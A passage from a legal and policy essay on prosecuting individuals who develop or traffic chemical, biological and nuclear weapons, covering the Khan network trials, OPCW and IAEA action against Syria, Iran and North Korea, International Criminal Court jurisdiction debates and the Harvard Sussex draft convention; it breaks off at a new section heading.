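Kellman then supposes that the customer carries out a germ attack in state C while some of the laboratory's staff are there but not taking part. The police there can arrest the attackers. To hold the laboratory's staff, they would need a charge of conspiracy or of aiding the attack. That would require evidence that the laboratory supplied critical material and that its staff either wanted the attack or knew it was coming. The evidence is in state A, and with no arrangement for legal assistance, Kellman thought it "virtually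 impossible" to make the case. He added that, on a broad reading of self-defence, state C might be entitled to destroy the laboratory, even though it would have a weaker claim to search it.

The dual criminality rule causes much of this difficulty. States generally extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, and many apply the same test before they search premises or freeze money for a foreign prosecutor. The rule protects people from punishment abroad for things their own country allows. If state C requests the laboratory's notebooks for an inquiry into developing biological weapons, state A can refuse because its code contains no such offence. State C could describe the inquiry as one into murder, which both countries punish, but it would then need some reason to connect the laboratory with killings, and before an attack there are none.

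Resolution 1540 now requires both state A and state B to have laws against private biological weapons work, although state B never joined the Convention. If state A has complied, its courts can try the staff for developing the weapon, and prosecutors do not need to prove a link to an attack. Foreign requests for evidence or extradition will also meet the dual criminality test.

If state A has not complied, Kellman's first answer still stands. The resolution binds governments and creates no offence that a scientist can commit, so a court in state A has no crime to convict the staff of, and a law passed after the scandal would not cover what they had already done. Nor does the resolution give state C any power over foreigners for work they did in state A. States may also choose civil penalties for breaches of the export rules. If state A imposes civil fines on illegal exporters and state C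 imprisons them, extradition fails because the conduct is a crime in only one of the two countries. And if the laboratory belongs to state A's defence ministry, state A will read the duty to legislate as not covering the laboratory's staff.

### The Khan network

The main test of national courts began in late 2003. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, had for years been selling the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of engineers and traders. The goods included gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium to the level a bomb needs. In October 2003 authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and that December Libya gave up its weapons programme and disclosed its suppliers.

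Libya never built a bomb, so there was no attack for anyone to be an accomplice to, but national prosecutors still obtained several convictions.

| Accused | Tried in | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gotthard Lerch, German engineer | Germany | Helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme, under weapons and export law | Five and a half years (2008) |
| Gerhard Wisser, German businessman in South Africa | South Africa | Offences under non-proliferation and nuclear energy law | 18 years, all suspended (2007) |
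| Daniel Geiges, Wisser's Swiss colleague | South Africa | Offences under the same laws | 13 years, all suspended (2008) |
| Urs and Marco Tinner, Swiss engineers | Switzerland | Helping a nuclear weapons programme, under the War Material Act | 50 and 41 months (2012) |
| Friedrich Tinner, their father | Switzerland | The same | 24 months, suspended (2012) |
| Henk Slebos, Dutch businessman | Netherlands | Unlicensed exports to Pakistan | One year, part suspended (2005) |

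All these courts applied suitable national statutes that their countries already had. Dual criminality did little to obstruct extradition between such countries. In 2005 Switzerland extradited Lerch to Germany, and Germany extradited Urs Tinner to Switzerland.

The punishments were mild for people who had helped to sell the means of making nuclear weapons. Wisser and Geiges admitted their offences and avoided prison, and the Tinner brothers had served their terms in custody before the verdict. The man in Düsseldorf received a longer prison term for ricin than any of them served. But all four were convicted, so national law did provide charges that prosecutors could use.

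Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who managed much of the network's trade from Dubai, was never tried. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Libya, detained him in 2004 under an internal security law that allowed detention without trial, and released him in 2008. The United Arab Emirates, where the network had its trading companies, did not pass a comprehensive export control act until 2007, and Malaysia did not pass one until 2010. Both countries were rather like Kellman's state A when the network was using them.

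Khan himself was tried only once, in his absence. He had worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a uranium enrichment company. In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him of attempted espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison, but an appeal court set the verdict aside in 1985 because the authorities had not served the summons properly. In February 2004 he confessed on Pakistani television to passing on nuclear technology, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but would not hand him over or let foreign investigators question him. He later withdrew the confession, and he died in 2021 without ever standing trial.

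Timing also made prosecution harder, because the Security Council adopted resolution 1540 nearly three months after the pardon and Pakistan passed its export control act that September. No court tried the officials in Libya, Iran or North Korea who had placed the orders.

### Why a state leaves its own programme alone

Pakistan's government maintained that Khan had acted alone. If so, he was exactly the kind of private dealer the Security Council had in mind, and a trial would have helped the government's case. But a defence lawyer would have asked who had guarded the laboratory, who had cleared the shipments and which generals knew, and the pardon avoided those questions.

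Prosecution is even harder when nobody claims that the suspect acted alone. The prosecutor works for the government that ordered the weapon, and that government has classified the files containing the proof. Using them in open court would mean admitting a breach of the treaty. Kellman concluded in 2001 that a state seeking such weapons is very unlikely to make it a crime to work on its own programme. Since then, most states have passed chemical weapons laws, many without an exception for officials. The offence now often exists in law, but nobody is willing to bring the charge.

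Kellman still saw some use in a clear criminal ban, because a government that receives evidence of a crime on its territory and declines to investigate shows the world that it does not object. The Khan affair only partly supports this argument. Khan's pardon increased suspicion of the Pakistani state, but Pakistan was by then an American ally against al-Qaeda and faced few consequences.

A new government may be willing to prosecute people who ran its predecessor's weapons programmes, but it can charge them only with offences that were already law under that predecessor. In 1999, after the end of apartheid, South Africa put Wouter Basson on trial. He was the military doctor who had run the old regime's secret chemical and biological weapons programme. The charges were murder, fraud and drug offences, and none was for making the weapons. The court acquitted him in 2002.

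### The three suspects at home

The minister's country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it should have a law that makes her secret programme a crime even if the shells never leave the bunker. There is about a two-in-three chance that it has enacted the full basic set of laws the Convention requires. But her cabinet colleagues and their officials would have to bring the charge, and they will not do so while her government lasts. If it falls, her successors can charge her under the law as it stood when she gave the order.

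The chemist is in the same position, with the added risk that a new government may prefer to use him as a witness rather than try him. Both can travel fairly safely. A foreign state the chemist visits has no duty under either convention or resolution 1540 to try him for work he did at home, and his own government will not request his extradition.

The trader is the most exposed to prosecution in a national court. Because he is a private person, resolution 1540 requires his country to have laws against dealers like him. If his country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, its penal law should also cover what he does abroad. The precursors count as chemical weapons under that Convention because they are meant for nerve gas. The reactors do not, but selling them is assistance, and a false statement about a pesticide factory is usually an export offence too. His government has no programme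 of its own to protect, so he can expect a trial if it has passed the laws. He can also expect a fairly short sentence, judging by the Khan network cases. If his country is one of the 27, there may be no offence to charge him with.

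## Why arms control treaties act against states and not individuals

If an informer told the OPCW about the minister's nerve-gas plant, diplomats and inspectors would contact her government, but a prosecutor might never do so. Governments designed the weapons treaties to work this way. Some of their reasons are good, and anyone who wants to imprison weapons makers has to answer them before drafting a new crime.

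### What happens after a breach

Inspection comes first, where a treaty provides for it. IAEA inspectors check the nuclear material a state has declared against what they find, and OPCW inspectors do much the same for chemical stocks and plants. Kellman notes that suspicion can also lead to a "special" nuclear inspection or a "challenge" chemical inspection, but only in a state that has joined the relevant treaty.

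Governments, not judges, then decide whether the state is in breach. At the IAEA, a board of 35 member states votes on whether a country has complied with its safeguards agreement, which gives inspectors access. The board can report a breach to the UN Security Council. At the OPCW, an Executive Council of 41 states can set a deadline for the state to comply. If the state misses the deadline, the conference of all the parties can suspend some of the state's rights and can take grave cases to the United Nations.

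Other states may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation, such as suspending a trade agreement, but are lawful because they respond to an earlier breach. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must aim to bring the offending state back into compliance, and may not involve force. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention also may not retaliate by making chemical weapons themselves, because they have promised never to do so "under any circumstances".

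The Security Council has the strongest powers and can impose embargoes, freeze assets or authorise force unless a permanent member vetoes the measure. Its sanctions, like the milder steps, are meant to end once the state complies.

### Syria, 2013 to 2026

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during its civil war and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which left the country for destruction the next year. But the declaration was false. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that Bashar al-Assad's government listed 26 locations, while the OPCW believed there were about 100 more.

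The gas attacks also continued. In April 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine, which hit a hospital. The Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, disclose everything else it still had, and correct its original declaration. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, an analysis from the Syrian Network for Human Rights, Syria did none of this.

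In April 2021 the parties voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights, as Oman Observer reported. Newsday notes that no member had faced this penalty before. The penalty was light, since Syria lost its vote and its right to stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation, but could still attend meetings. The Security Council had promised sanctions in 2013 if Syria broke its commitments, but Russia and China vetoed them in 2017.

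After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW gained access that suspending Syria's rights had not secured. From March 2025 the new authorities let its teams visit suspected sites, interview former experts and read documents that had been out of reach for more than a decade. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every outstanding measure before its rights could be restored. In November 2025 the parties adopted OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Executive Council restore them in view of "any progress made", without setting a precedent. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, although by Abdulghany's count 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions about the old programme were still unresolved ten days earlier.

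The cooperation has produced results. *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that inspectors found 42 undeclared aerial bombs in May 2026 and verified their destruction in August. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), published by the Syrian state news agency, adds that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014.

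### Iran and North Korea

The IAEA board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, over undeclared nuclear work. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and, when it refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions. A deal in 2015 suspended the sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme. It also created a "snapback" procedure that a veto could not block. If a party to the deal complained, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. The United States left the deal in 2018 and failed to trigger snapback in 2020, but Britain, France and Germany succeeded in September 2025. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions suspended, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

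By then force had largely replaced diplomacy. The IAEA board had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. The vote can hardly have caused the attack, which must have taken months to prepare. Iran nevertheless suspended cooperation with the inspectors. When the board passed another resolution that November, Iran cancelled an arrangement for inspecting the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

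On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president replied that his country would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports that in late November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said it was ready to quickly pass a law on leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty once the leadership decided to.

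North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA board found it in breach in 1993, after it refused a special inspection. It announced its withdrawal that year, suspended the announcement a day before it took effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. It tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, and the Security Council responded with increasingly severe sanctions. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that North Korea expelled the head of the Swiss diplomatic office over the sanctions in November 2026.

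### Dismantling a programme needs a government

These cases hardly show that acting against states works, but a prosecutor would have struggled to do better, partly because weapons programmes are state policy. Convicting Assad in 2021 would have left the 42 bombs hidden. Only a government can open the sites, hand over the records and guard the stock until inspectors destroy it. Abdulghany points out that Syria remained bound by the Convention after the regime fell, so the new rulers inherited a duty to clear up weapons they had not made, whereas criminal guilt would not have passed to them.

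Inspectors also depend on people who have something to hide. The OPCW has interviewed former experts in Syria, including people whom a new offence of making chemical weapons would cover. A chemist who expects ten years in prison for his answers will probably say nothing. The Convention also relies on disclosure, since a state that joins must declare and destroy its old weapons but faces no penalty for having had them. But prosecutors in ordinary criminal cases deal with the same problem by offering immunity or a shorter sentence to those who talk, and sometimes the threat of prison makes them talk. Iran's case also weakens the argument that prosecution would discourage cooperation, because cooperation there broke down without anyone facing trial.

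Prosecution would also make it harder to bargain with leaders. A government can trade inspections for sanctions relief, as Iran did in 2015, but a court cannot offer to suspend a conviction in return for a centrifuge plant. Assad probably would not have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 if doing so had exposed him to trial for the arsenal he was declaring. Article 16 of the Rome Statute partly solves this problem by letting the Security Council halt a case for renewable periods of twelve months, although a leader might not trust a promise that must be renewed every year. The bargains themselves have had limited success. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb twelve years after accepting a deal, and Syria kept part of its arsenal.

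### Proof, withdrawal and the five nuclear-weapon states

Arms control bodies need less proof than criminal courts. The OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force on "reasonable grounds to believe", a standard that is enough for an arrest warrant at the International Criminal Court but not for a conviction. In September 2026 the IAEA had to prove only that Iran had stopped it from checking, not that Iran had diverted uranium. Much of the evidence on secret programmes also comes from intelligence agencies, which are reluctant to reveal their sources to defence lawyers. Urs Tinner, one of the Swiss engineers in the Khan network, has said that he was working with the CIA. Before the Tinners' trial, the Swiss government destroyed part of the file, including weapon designs.

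The need for proof beyond reasonable doubt is a real obstacle to prosecution, but it is an odd reason to prefer the existing system. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 on intelligence about weapons stocks that searchers never found, and requiring that standard of proof would have been a good thing in that case.

The risk of withdrawal is a better reason for caution. Leaders who face prison for breaking a treaty may leave it or never join, and a ruler who expects arrest on losing power has one more reason to keep the bomb. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty without any such threat, and Iran is debating withdrawal under bombardment and sanctions. Any serious pressure carries this risk. It is a stronger argument against criminal penalties that apply only to treaty members than against penalties that would apply to people whether or not their country stayed in the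 treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty creates a further problem for nuclear weapons because it exempts five states from its ban on acquiring them. A French engineer can lawfully design a warhead, but an Iranian engineer who does the same puts his country in breach. Kellman thought this structure undermined any claim that a state's possession of nuclear weapons is necessarily a crime, especially if the state never joined the treaty. Ordinary criminal law makes similar distinctions, such as allowing a pharmacist but not a dealer to keep morphine, but there a legislature with authority over both made the rule. The five nuclear-weapon states include the treaty's main authors, and each can veto Security Council action against itself. The objection does not apply to chemical and biological weapons, because no state has such an exemption for them.

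### Crimes of states

International lawyers once considered treating states themselves as criminals. In 1976 the International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that drafts rules for governments to adopt, provisionally approved Article 19 of its text on state responsibility. The article separated ordinary breaches, called delicts, from "international crimes", those so serious that the whole international community recognised them as crimes. Its examples were aggression, colonial domination by force, slavery, genocide, apartheid and massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas. It did not mention weapons programmes, though a lawyer could have argued that a secret arsenal breached an obligation essential to peace, the wording that covered aggression.

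The Commission never settled what would follow from the label. No court could try a state, and its taxpayers would have to pay any heavy fine, even those who had opposed the crime. France, Britain and the United States were among the governments that objected. The Commission set the article aside in 1998, and its final text of 2001 instead covers serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty can override. Other states must cooperate to end such a breach, and may not recognise its results or help to maintain them. These duties fall short of punishment, so anyone who wants punishment for a weapons programme has to seek it against the people who ran it.

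### The case for punishing people as well

In *The Criminalization of the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2012), Patrick McDade, a former American prosecutor, argues that the existing system puts pressure on the wrong people. He says the Security Council has relied on diplomacy, sanctions and force. He thinks that diplomacy failed with Iran and North Korea, that the Iraq war showed force to be too costly for regular use, and that regimes shift the harm from sanctions onto their citizens and then blame the Council. He wants leaders, elites, scientists and engineers to face the threat of prosecution, and proposes a tribunal and amendments to the Rome Statute for this purpose.

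A footnote in McDade's paper quotes a television interviewer's claim that sanctions had killed half a million Iraqi children, a figure that later research discredited. But sanctions on a whole economy do hurt people who have no say in weapons policy, and the Security Council partly accepted this when its Iran resolutions froze the assets of named officials and scientists. One of those named in 2007 was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who died in a 2020 ambush near Tehran that Iran blamed on Israel. Israeli strikes killed more nuclear scientists in June 2025. These killings happened after McDade wrote, and they strengthen his case because they show that individuals are already punished for weapons programmes without a charge, a defence lawyer or a judge. A trial would be fairer, but a state that can kill a scientist with a missile may not be willing to wait for an arrest.

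Meselson and Robinson argue that every weapons programme results from decisions by individuals, and that the threat of trial would deter some of the people who make those decisions. They also think that only an international crime can express universal condemnation, which separate national statutes cannot. Neither they nor McDade can show how much deterrence to expect, since no international court has tried anyone solely for making a weapon.

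States and individuals are already held responsible in parallel. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was trying the men who had carried it out. For the invasion of Ukraine, the Council of Europe has set up a register of the damage for which Ukraine wants Russia to pay, alongside the special tribunal for individuals. Syria is now being handled in a similar way. Abdulghany stresses that restoring the state's rights changes nothing for the people behind the gas attacks, and the OPCW keeps evidence for UN investigators. Abdulghany also wants inspectors to take and preserve samples before they destroy the remaining stock, because disarmament can otherwise destroy evidence that prosecutors need.

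Kellman argued in 2001 that criminal law need not displace diplomacy, and that without criminal law governments may turn to force when an arrest would serve them better. The objections to prosecution are also much weaker for some suspects than for others. Prosecuting a trader does little to hinder inspectors, who can dismantle the plant without his consent. The objections are stronger for a chemist, whose help inspectors may need until they have finished, and strongest for a minister, who, while in office, may have to agree to let them in.

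## Choosing between a court's jurisdiction and a duty to prosecute or extradite

States have two ways to give a court the power to try the people behind a weapons programme. They can add the making of prohibited weapons to the list of crimes before the International Criminal Court, or they can agree a treaty under which each party makes the conduct a crime in its own law and holds the trials itself. Lawyers call offences under such treaties, such as hijacking, hostage-taking and drug trafficking, treaty crimes.

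Most of these treaties require each party to make the offence a crime with serious penalties. Each party must also give its courts jurisdiction over acts committed on its territory or by its nationals, and over any suspect found there, wherever the act took place. If it finds a suspect on its territory, it must either extradite him or refer the case to its own prosecutors, who may drop it if the evidence is too weak. Because the act is a crime in every party, dual criminality no longer blocks extradition. The biological and chemical weapons conventions lack this duty to extradite or refer for prosecution, which is why the chemist from the nerve-gas plant can travel abroad fairly safely.

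### The annex of 1994

The International Law Commission wrote the first draft of the Court's statute, which covered crimes under treaties named in an annex as well as the four core crimes. The General Assembly had referred the question of a permanent court to the Commission after Trinidad and Tobago, concerned about drug trafficking, revived the campaign for one in 1989. Small states feared that traffickers could intimidate their judges and even destabilise their governments.

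The International Law Commission's *Draft Statute for an International Criminal Court with commentaries* (1994) sets two tests for including a treaty in its annex. The treaty must define the crime clearly enough for a court to apply the definition, and it must either contain a duty to prosecute or extradite or allow for trial by an international court. Fourteen treaties met both tests, covering crimes including hijacking, attacks on diplomats, torture, apartheid and drug trafficking.

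The Commission left the Biological Weapons Convention off the list because the Convention creates no criminal offences, does not extend any state's jurisdiction and has no rules on extradition. The Chemical Weapons Convention was ineligible because it was not yet in force, and it would have failed the extradition test anyway. So weapons-making stayed off the list because of how governments had written the weapons treaties, not because the Commission thought it too trivial for an international court.

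The draft had two further features that could be adopted for a proliferation offence. First, the Court could hear a treaty crime case only if the particular conduct was an "exceptionally serious" crime of international concern, because the International Law Commission thought national courts could deal with most cases. Second, the Court needed the consent of the state holding the suspect and of the state where the act took place. A party to the statute that withheld consent still had to prosecute or extradite, because the Commission wanted to stop states from in effect giving asylum to the accused. Some Commission members thought the need for consent would cripple the Court in many cases.

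### Resolution E and the proposals of 2009

Terrorism and drug trafficking were still in the draft statute when governments met in Rome in 1998. According to *The Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court* (1999), Algeria, India, Sri Lanka and Turkey proposed including terrorism as a crime against humanity, and Barbados, Dominica, Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago proposed a new definition of the drug offence. The conference rejected the terrorism proposals and reached no consensus on the drug offence.

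The states that wanted the Court to cover terrorism and drug trafficking got a resolution instead. Resolution E, in the Final Act published by the United Nations (1998), calls terrorist acts "serious crimes of concern to the international community" and drug trafficking a very serious crime. It regrets that "no generally acceptable definition" could be agreed and recommends that a later review conference look for one and add both crimes to the Court's list. It does not mention weapons and imposes no obligations.

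Before the review conference at Kampala, the Netherlands suggested listing terrorism in the Rome Statute at once and postponing trials until states had agreed a definition, as the Rome conference had done with aggression. Trinidad and Tobago, with Belize, proposed a fully defined drug offence. It covered acts from organising and financing production to brokerage and transport, if they were large-scale, crossed borders and threatened "the peace, order and security of a State or region". The website Human Rights and Drugs (2009), which reproduced the text, called the definition very wide and in many ways problematic.

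Neither proposal reached the Kampala Review Conference. The Netherlands withdrew its proposal on 5 June 2013, and the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2013) gives no reason. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024), the drug proposal was still formally pending in 2024, but Trinidad and Tobago chose not to present it at either of that year's meetings.

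### Do the reasons apply to weapons?

Opponents of the Dutch proposal mostly objected that terrorism had no agreed definition. States had been negotiating a general terrorism convention at the United Nations for years without concluding one, and several delegations refused to list an undefined crime. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on the Review Conference* (2009), others replied that sixteen conventions already criminalised most terrorist conduct.

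This objection is weak for chemical weapons, which the 1993 Convention defines by purpose in terms that 193 states have accepted. The biological convention's definition is looser but also settled. Nuclear weapons are harder because the difficulty lies in who may lawfully have them, rather than in what they are. Even where the weapon is defined, defining the crime requires deciding how far work on a nerve agent must go before it becomes an offence, and what the chemist must have known. Governments have held up the terrorism convention by disagreeing about whose violence to count, and these questions look easier than that one.

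Delegations also feared overloading the Court. In 2009 it had not yet completed a full cycle of proceedings, and some delegations wanted it to keep its limited staff and money for the crimes chosen in 1998. The fear was reasonable for drug trafficking, which national courts prosecute in enormous numbers. Weapons cases are rare, and even the Khan affair led to only seven convictions. Each case would be expensive, with classified evidence and expert witnesses on both sides. A seriousness test like the Commission's would exclude small cases, such as one person making ricin at home.

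A related doubt about gravity is more troublesome. Some delegations questioned whether drug crimes were as grave as the Court's existing crimes, and when Belgium proposed adding the use of chemical weapons, some questioned whether even that was grave enough. Belgium answered that the Statute already contained less grave offences, such as destroying cultural property. Delegations that doubt the gravity of using chemical weapons will have stronger doubts about making them.

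The remaining reason was that national courts already handle these crimes. Trinidad and Tobago disputed this for drugs. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on the Review Conference* (2009), it argued that trafficking placed an inordinate burden on the police and courts of many states, and that extradition agreements had not brought the major figures to trial. For weapons, the Khan cases support relying on national courts where the suspect is a private trader, but not where he is a minister or a chief scientist whose government wanted the weapon.

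Opponents of the Dutch proposal could also point out that terrorism on a large enough scale is already a crime against humanity, so leaving it off the list mattered less than it seemed. No existing crime covers a weapons programme in this way before anyone fires the weapon. Together, the arguments of 2009 are good reasons to keep smugglers out of the International Criminal Court but poor reasons to keep out the people who run a state's programme.

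### Four treaties on nuclear terrorism and transport

When governments agreed to punish some acts of proliferation, they did so by treaty. They finished three texts in 2005, the year after Security Council resolution 1540, and a fourth in Beijing in 2010. All four contain the duty to prosecute or extradite.

| Treaty | Main acts that bear on proliferation | States that had joined by 2025 (approximate) |
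|---|---|---|
| Nuclear terrorism convention (2005) | Possessing radioactive material, or making or possessing a nuclear or radioactive device, in order to kill, injure or do serious damage | 125 |
| Amended nuclear material convention (2005) | Stealing nuclear material; moving it across a border without lawful authority; sabotaging a nuclear facility | 140 |
| Shipping protocol (2005) | Transporting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to make them, by ship | 50 to 60 |
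| Beijing aviation convention (2010) | The same by aircraft; releasing such weapons from an aircraft | 50 |

The nuclear terrorism convention comes closest to the missing offence, because it criminalises making a device even if nobody uses it. The prosecutor must prove that the maker intended to cause death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. A dealer who builds a device only to sell it might lack that intent, though he could be liable as an accomplice if he knew what his customer planned.

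The nuclear material convention was adopted in 1979 to protect nuclear material in international transport. An amendment extended it to material and facilities inside a country and added the smuggling offence, which requires no intent to hurt anyone. The amendment did not enter into force until 2016 because two-thirds of the parties had to accept it. The convention covers only civilian material, so it does not apply to uranium in a military programme.

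The shipping protocol is the most useful of the four against the hypothetical trader. It does not require a terrorist customer, so supplying a government can also be an offence. For a finished weapon, the person need only have known what it was, and the protocol's definition of a chemical weapon includes precursors intended for one. For equipment that contributes significantly to making a weapon, the person must have intended it for that use. A trader who ships both precursors and reactors, and no longer believes they are for a pesticide factory, is at greater legal risk over the precursors, because he could argue that he sold the reactors only for the money. The offence covers people who arrange or control a shipment, so he need not be aboard the ship.

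Under the shipping protocol, carrying nuclear material or equipment is not an offence if the transfer is consistent with a state party's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Beijing convention has a similar clause, but it also punishes those who cause or facilitate unlawful transport by air, so a freight agent could be liable.

Together, the four treaties leave large gaps. None makes it an offence to manufacture a chemical or biological weapon. A trader who sends reactors by lorry commits no offence under the shipping or aviation treaty. Far fewer states have joined those two treaties than the two nuclear ones.

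### Soldiers on official duty

All four treaties exclude the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, where the law of war governs them, and the official activities of a state's military forces, so far as other rules of international law govern them. An army officer who moves warheads on orders commits no offence under any of the treaties. The nuclear terrorism convention also does not address whether states may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Russia, China, India and the United States have all joined that convention, and nuclear-armed states would have been very unlikely to join without such clauses.

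The exclusion covers military forces, not every official. The nuclear terrorism convention extends the term "military forces" to civilians who support the armed forces, but only if they are under the forces' formal command, control and responsibility. A chemist employed by a civilian ministry might not be covered. He would then argue that he had not acted "unlawfully", as the definition of the offence requires, because his government had authorised everything he did.

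Treaties that define crimes do not have to exempt the state. The 1984 Convention against Torture covers torture only if a public official is involved, and it imposes a full duty to prosecute or extradite. Senegal sheltered Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, from 1990. Belgium sued, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal must put him before its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016, about 25 years after he lost power and took refuge in Senegal.

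### What speaks for each form

A treaty duty to prosecute or extradite can bind countries that reject the International Criminal Court. Russia, China, India and the United States are outside the Rome Statute but have accepted this duty for nuclear terrorism. Such a treaty also uses existing police forces and prisons, and suspects risk arrest in every member state. It is clearly the better option for prosecuting illicit weapons traders, because they mainly fear arrest at an airport, and national courts can establish offences such as lying on a customs form.

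The weakness of a duty to prosecute or extradite is that the state holding the suspect chooses between the two, and the minister's own state will not genuinely do either. It can pass her file to a prosecutor who closes it. Under complementarity, the Court could step in after such a sham if the offence were within its jurisdiction. The Court also does not recognise the immunity that would probably protect a serving minister in foreign courts. But unless the Security Council referred the case, the Court could try only people with a link to states that had accepted the new crime. Delegations also warned in 2009 that adding disputed crimes might discourage countries from joining the Statute, a concern that applies especially to governments with weapons programmes.

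States can give an international court jurisdiction over a crime and also accept a duty to prosecute or extradite suspects. The International Law Commission's 1996 *Draft Code of Crimes against the Peace and Security of Mankind* included a duty to extradite or prosecute for crimes such as genocide "without prejudice to the jurisdiction of an international criminal court". It reserved aggression for an international court, except where a state tries its own nationals. Without that rule, a judge in one country would have to decide whether another country had committed aggression. Trying a foreign minister for her government's secret arsenal would raise much the same difficulty, but trying a private dealer would not.

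That is a reason to begin with a treaty that omits the exemption for official duties, and to give the Court jurisdiction over leaders later if enough states will accept it. The Harvard Sussex draft takes the form of a treaty on chemical and biological weapons. The drawback of starting with a treaty is that for some years the new law would mainly affect traders and scientists who travel, and hardly at all the people who gave them their orders.

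## Drafting an offence of developing or spreading prohibited weapons

A treaty that obliges states to try or extradite people who develop or spread prohibited weapons has to define the offence, and courts will read the definition strictly. The drafters must decide when research becomes development, how to treat goods that also have innocent uses, what the accused must have known, whether to include minor cases, and whom to exempt.

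Three published proposals differ on almost all of these points. The Harvard Sussex Program wrote a complete treaty on chemical and biological weapons. Barry Kellman, who reviewed that treaty in 2001, outlined a crime that a prosecutor could prove without showing what the accused intended. Patrick McDade drafted a set of nuclear offences in 2012, with clauses meant for both a special tribunal and the International Criminal Court.

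### The Harvard Sussex draft

Matthew Meselson and Julian Robinson began drafting a treaty in January 1996. The Harvard Sussex Program's *International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1996) describes the case they had in mind, in which someone makes biological weapons in state A and later travels to state B. State A does not prosecute, perhaps because it is complicit. The treaty would oblige state B to try or extradite that person, who could then never travel safely.

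They revised the text at Harvard in January 1997 and at Cambridge University in May 1998. Three members of the International Law Commission attended the Cambridge meeting, along with officials from the British defence and foreign ministries and the US Justice Department. The text appeared that December in the Harvard Sussex Program's journal, *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998).

Article I of the *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Developing* biological or chemical weapons makes it an offence for any person to "knowingly" develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain such a weapon, or transfer one to anybody. It also covers using a weapon, preparing to use one, and building or keeping a plant intended for making them. Helping, encouraging or ordering anyone to do these things is also an offence, as are attempts and threats to use the weapons. Most of the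 verbs come from Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with "Any person" in place of "Each State Party".

This wording removes the obstacles that defeated the charges under the Rome Statute. The prosecutor does not have to prove that there was a war or an attack, or that the suspect directs a state. An order to make nerve gas is a crime as soon as the minister gives it. A supplier who helps "in any way" is liable if he knows what he is helping with, even if he cares only about the money.

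Article V requires each party to give its courts jurisdiction over offences on its territory, offences by its nationals anywhere, and offences meant to harm the state or its nationals. If somebody has used a weapon, jurisdiction is universal. Article VIII adds the usual duty to extradite or prosecute any suspect found on a party's territory.

The drafters have explained these articles in two incompatible ways, and the difference matters greatly to the chemist. Article V also calls for a state to have jurisdiction over every Article I offence when the suspect is present and the state does not extradite him. Meselson and Robinson take this to cover anyone on the state's territory, whatever their nationality and wherever they acted. But the *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, which the program drew up in about 2008, treats the provision as adding no new ground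 of jurisdiction. On that reading, a state could not itself try a visiting foreigner who had only made weapons abroad, unless he had meant to harm that state or its nationals.

The plain words and the example of states A and B support Meselson and Robinson, but the disagreement was an old one. In the notes of the Cambridge meeting, *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998), some participants thought a refusal to extradite was enough to give a state jurisdiction. Others asked where the power to try the suspect would come from if no party had any ordinary link with the case. Defence lawyers would certainly raise this question, so a final treaty would have to settle it.

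### Where research ends

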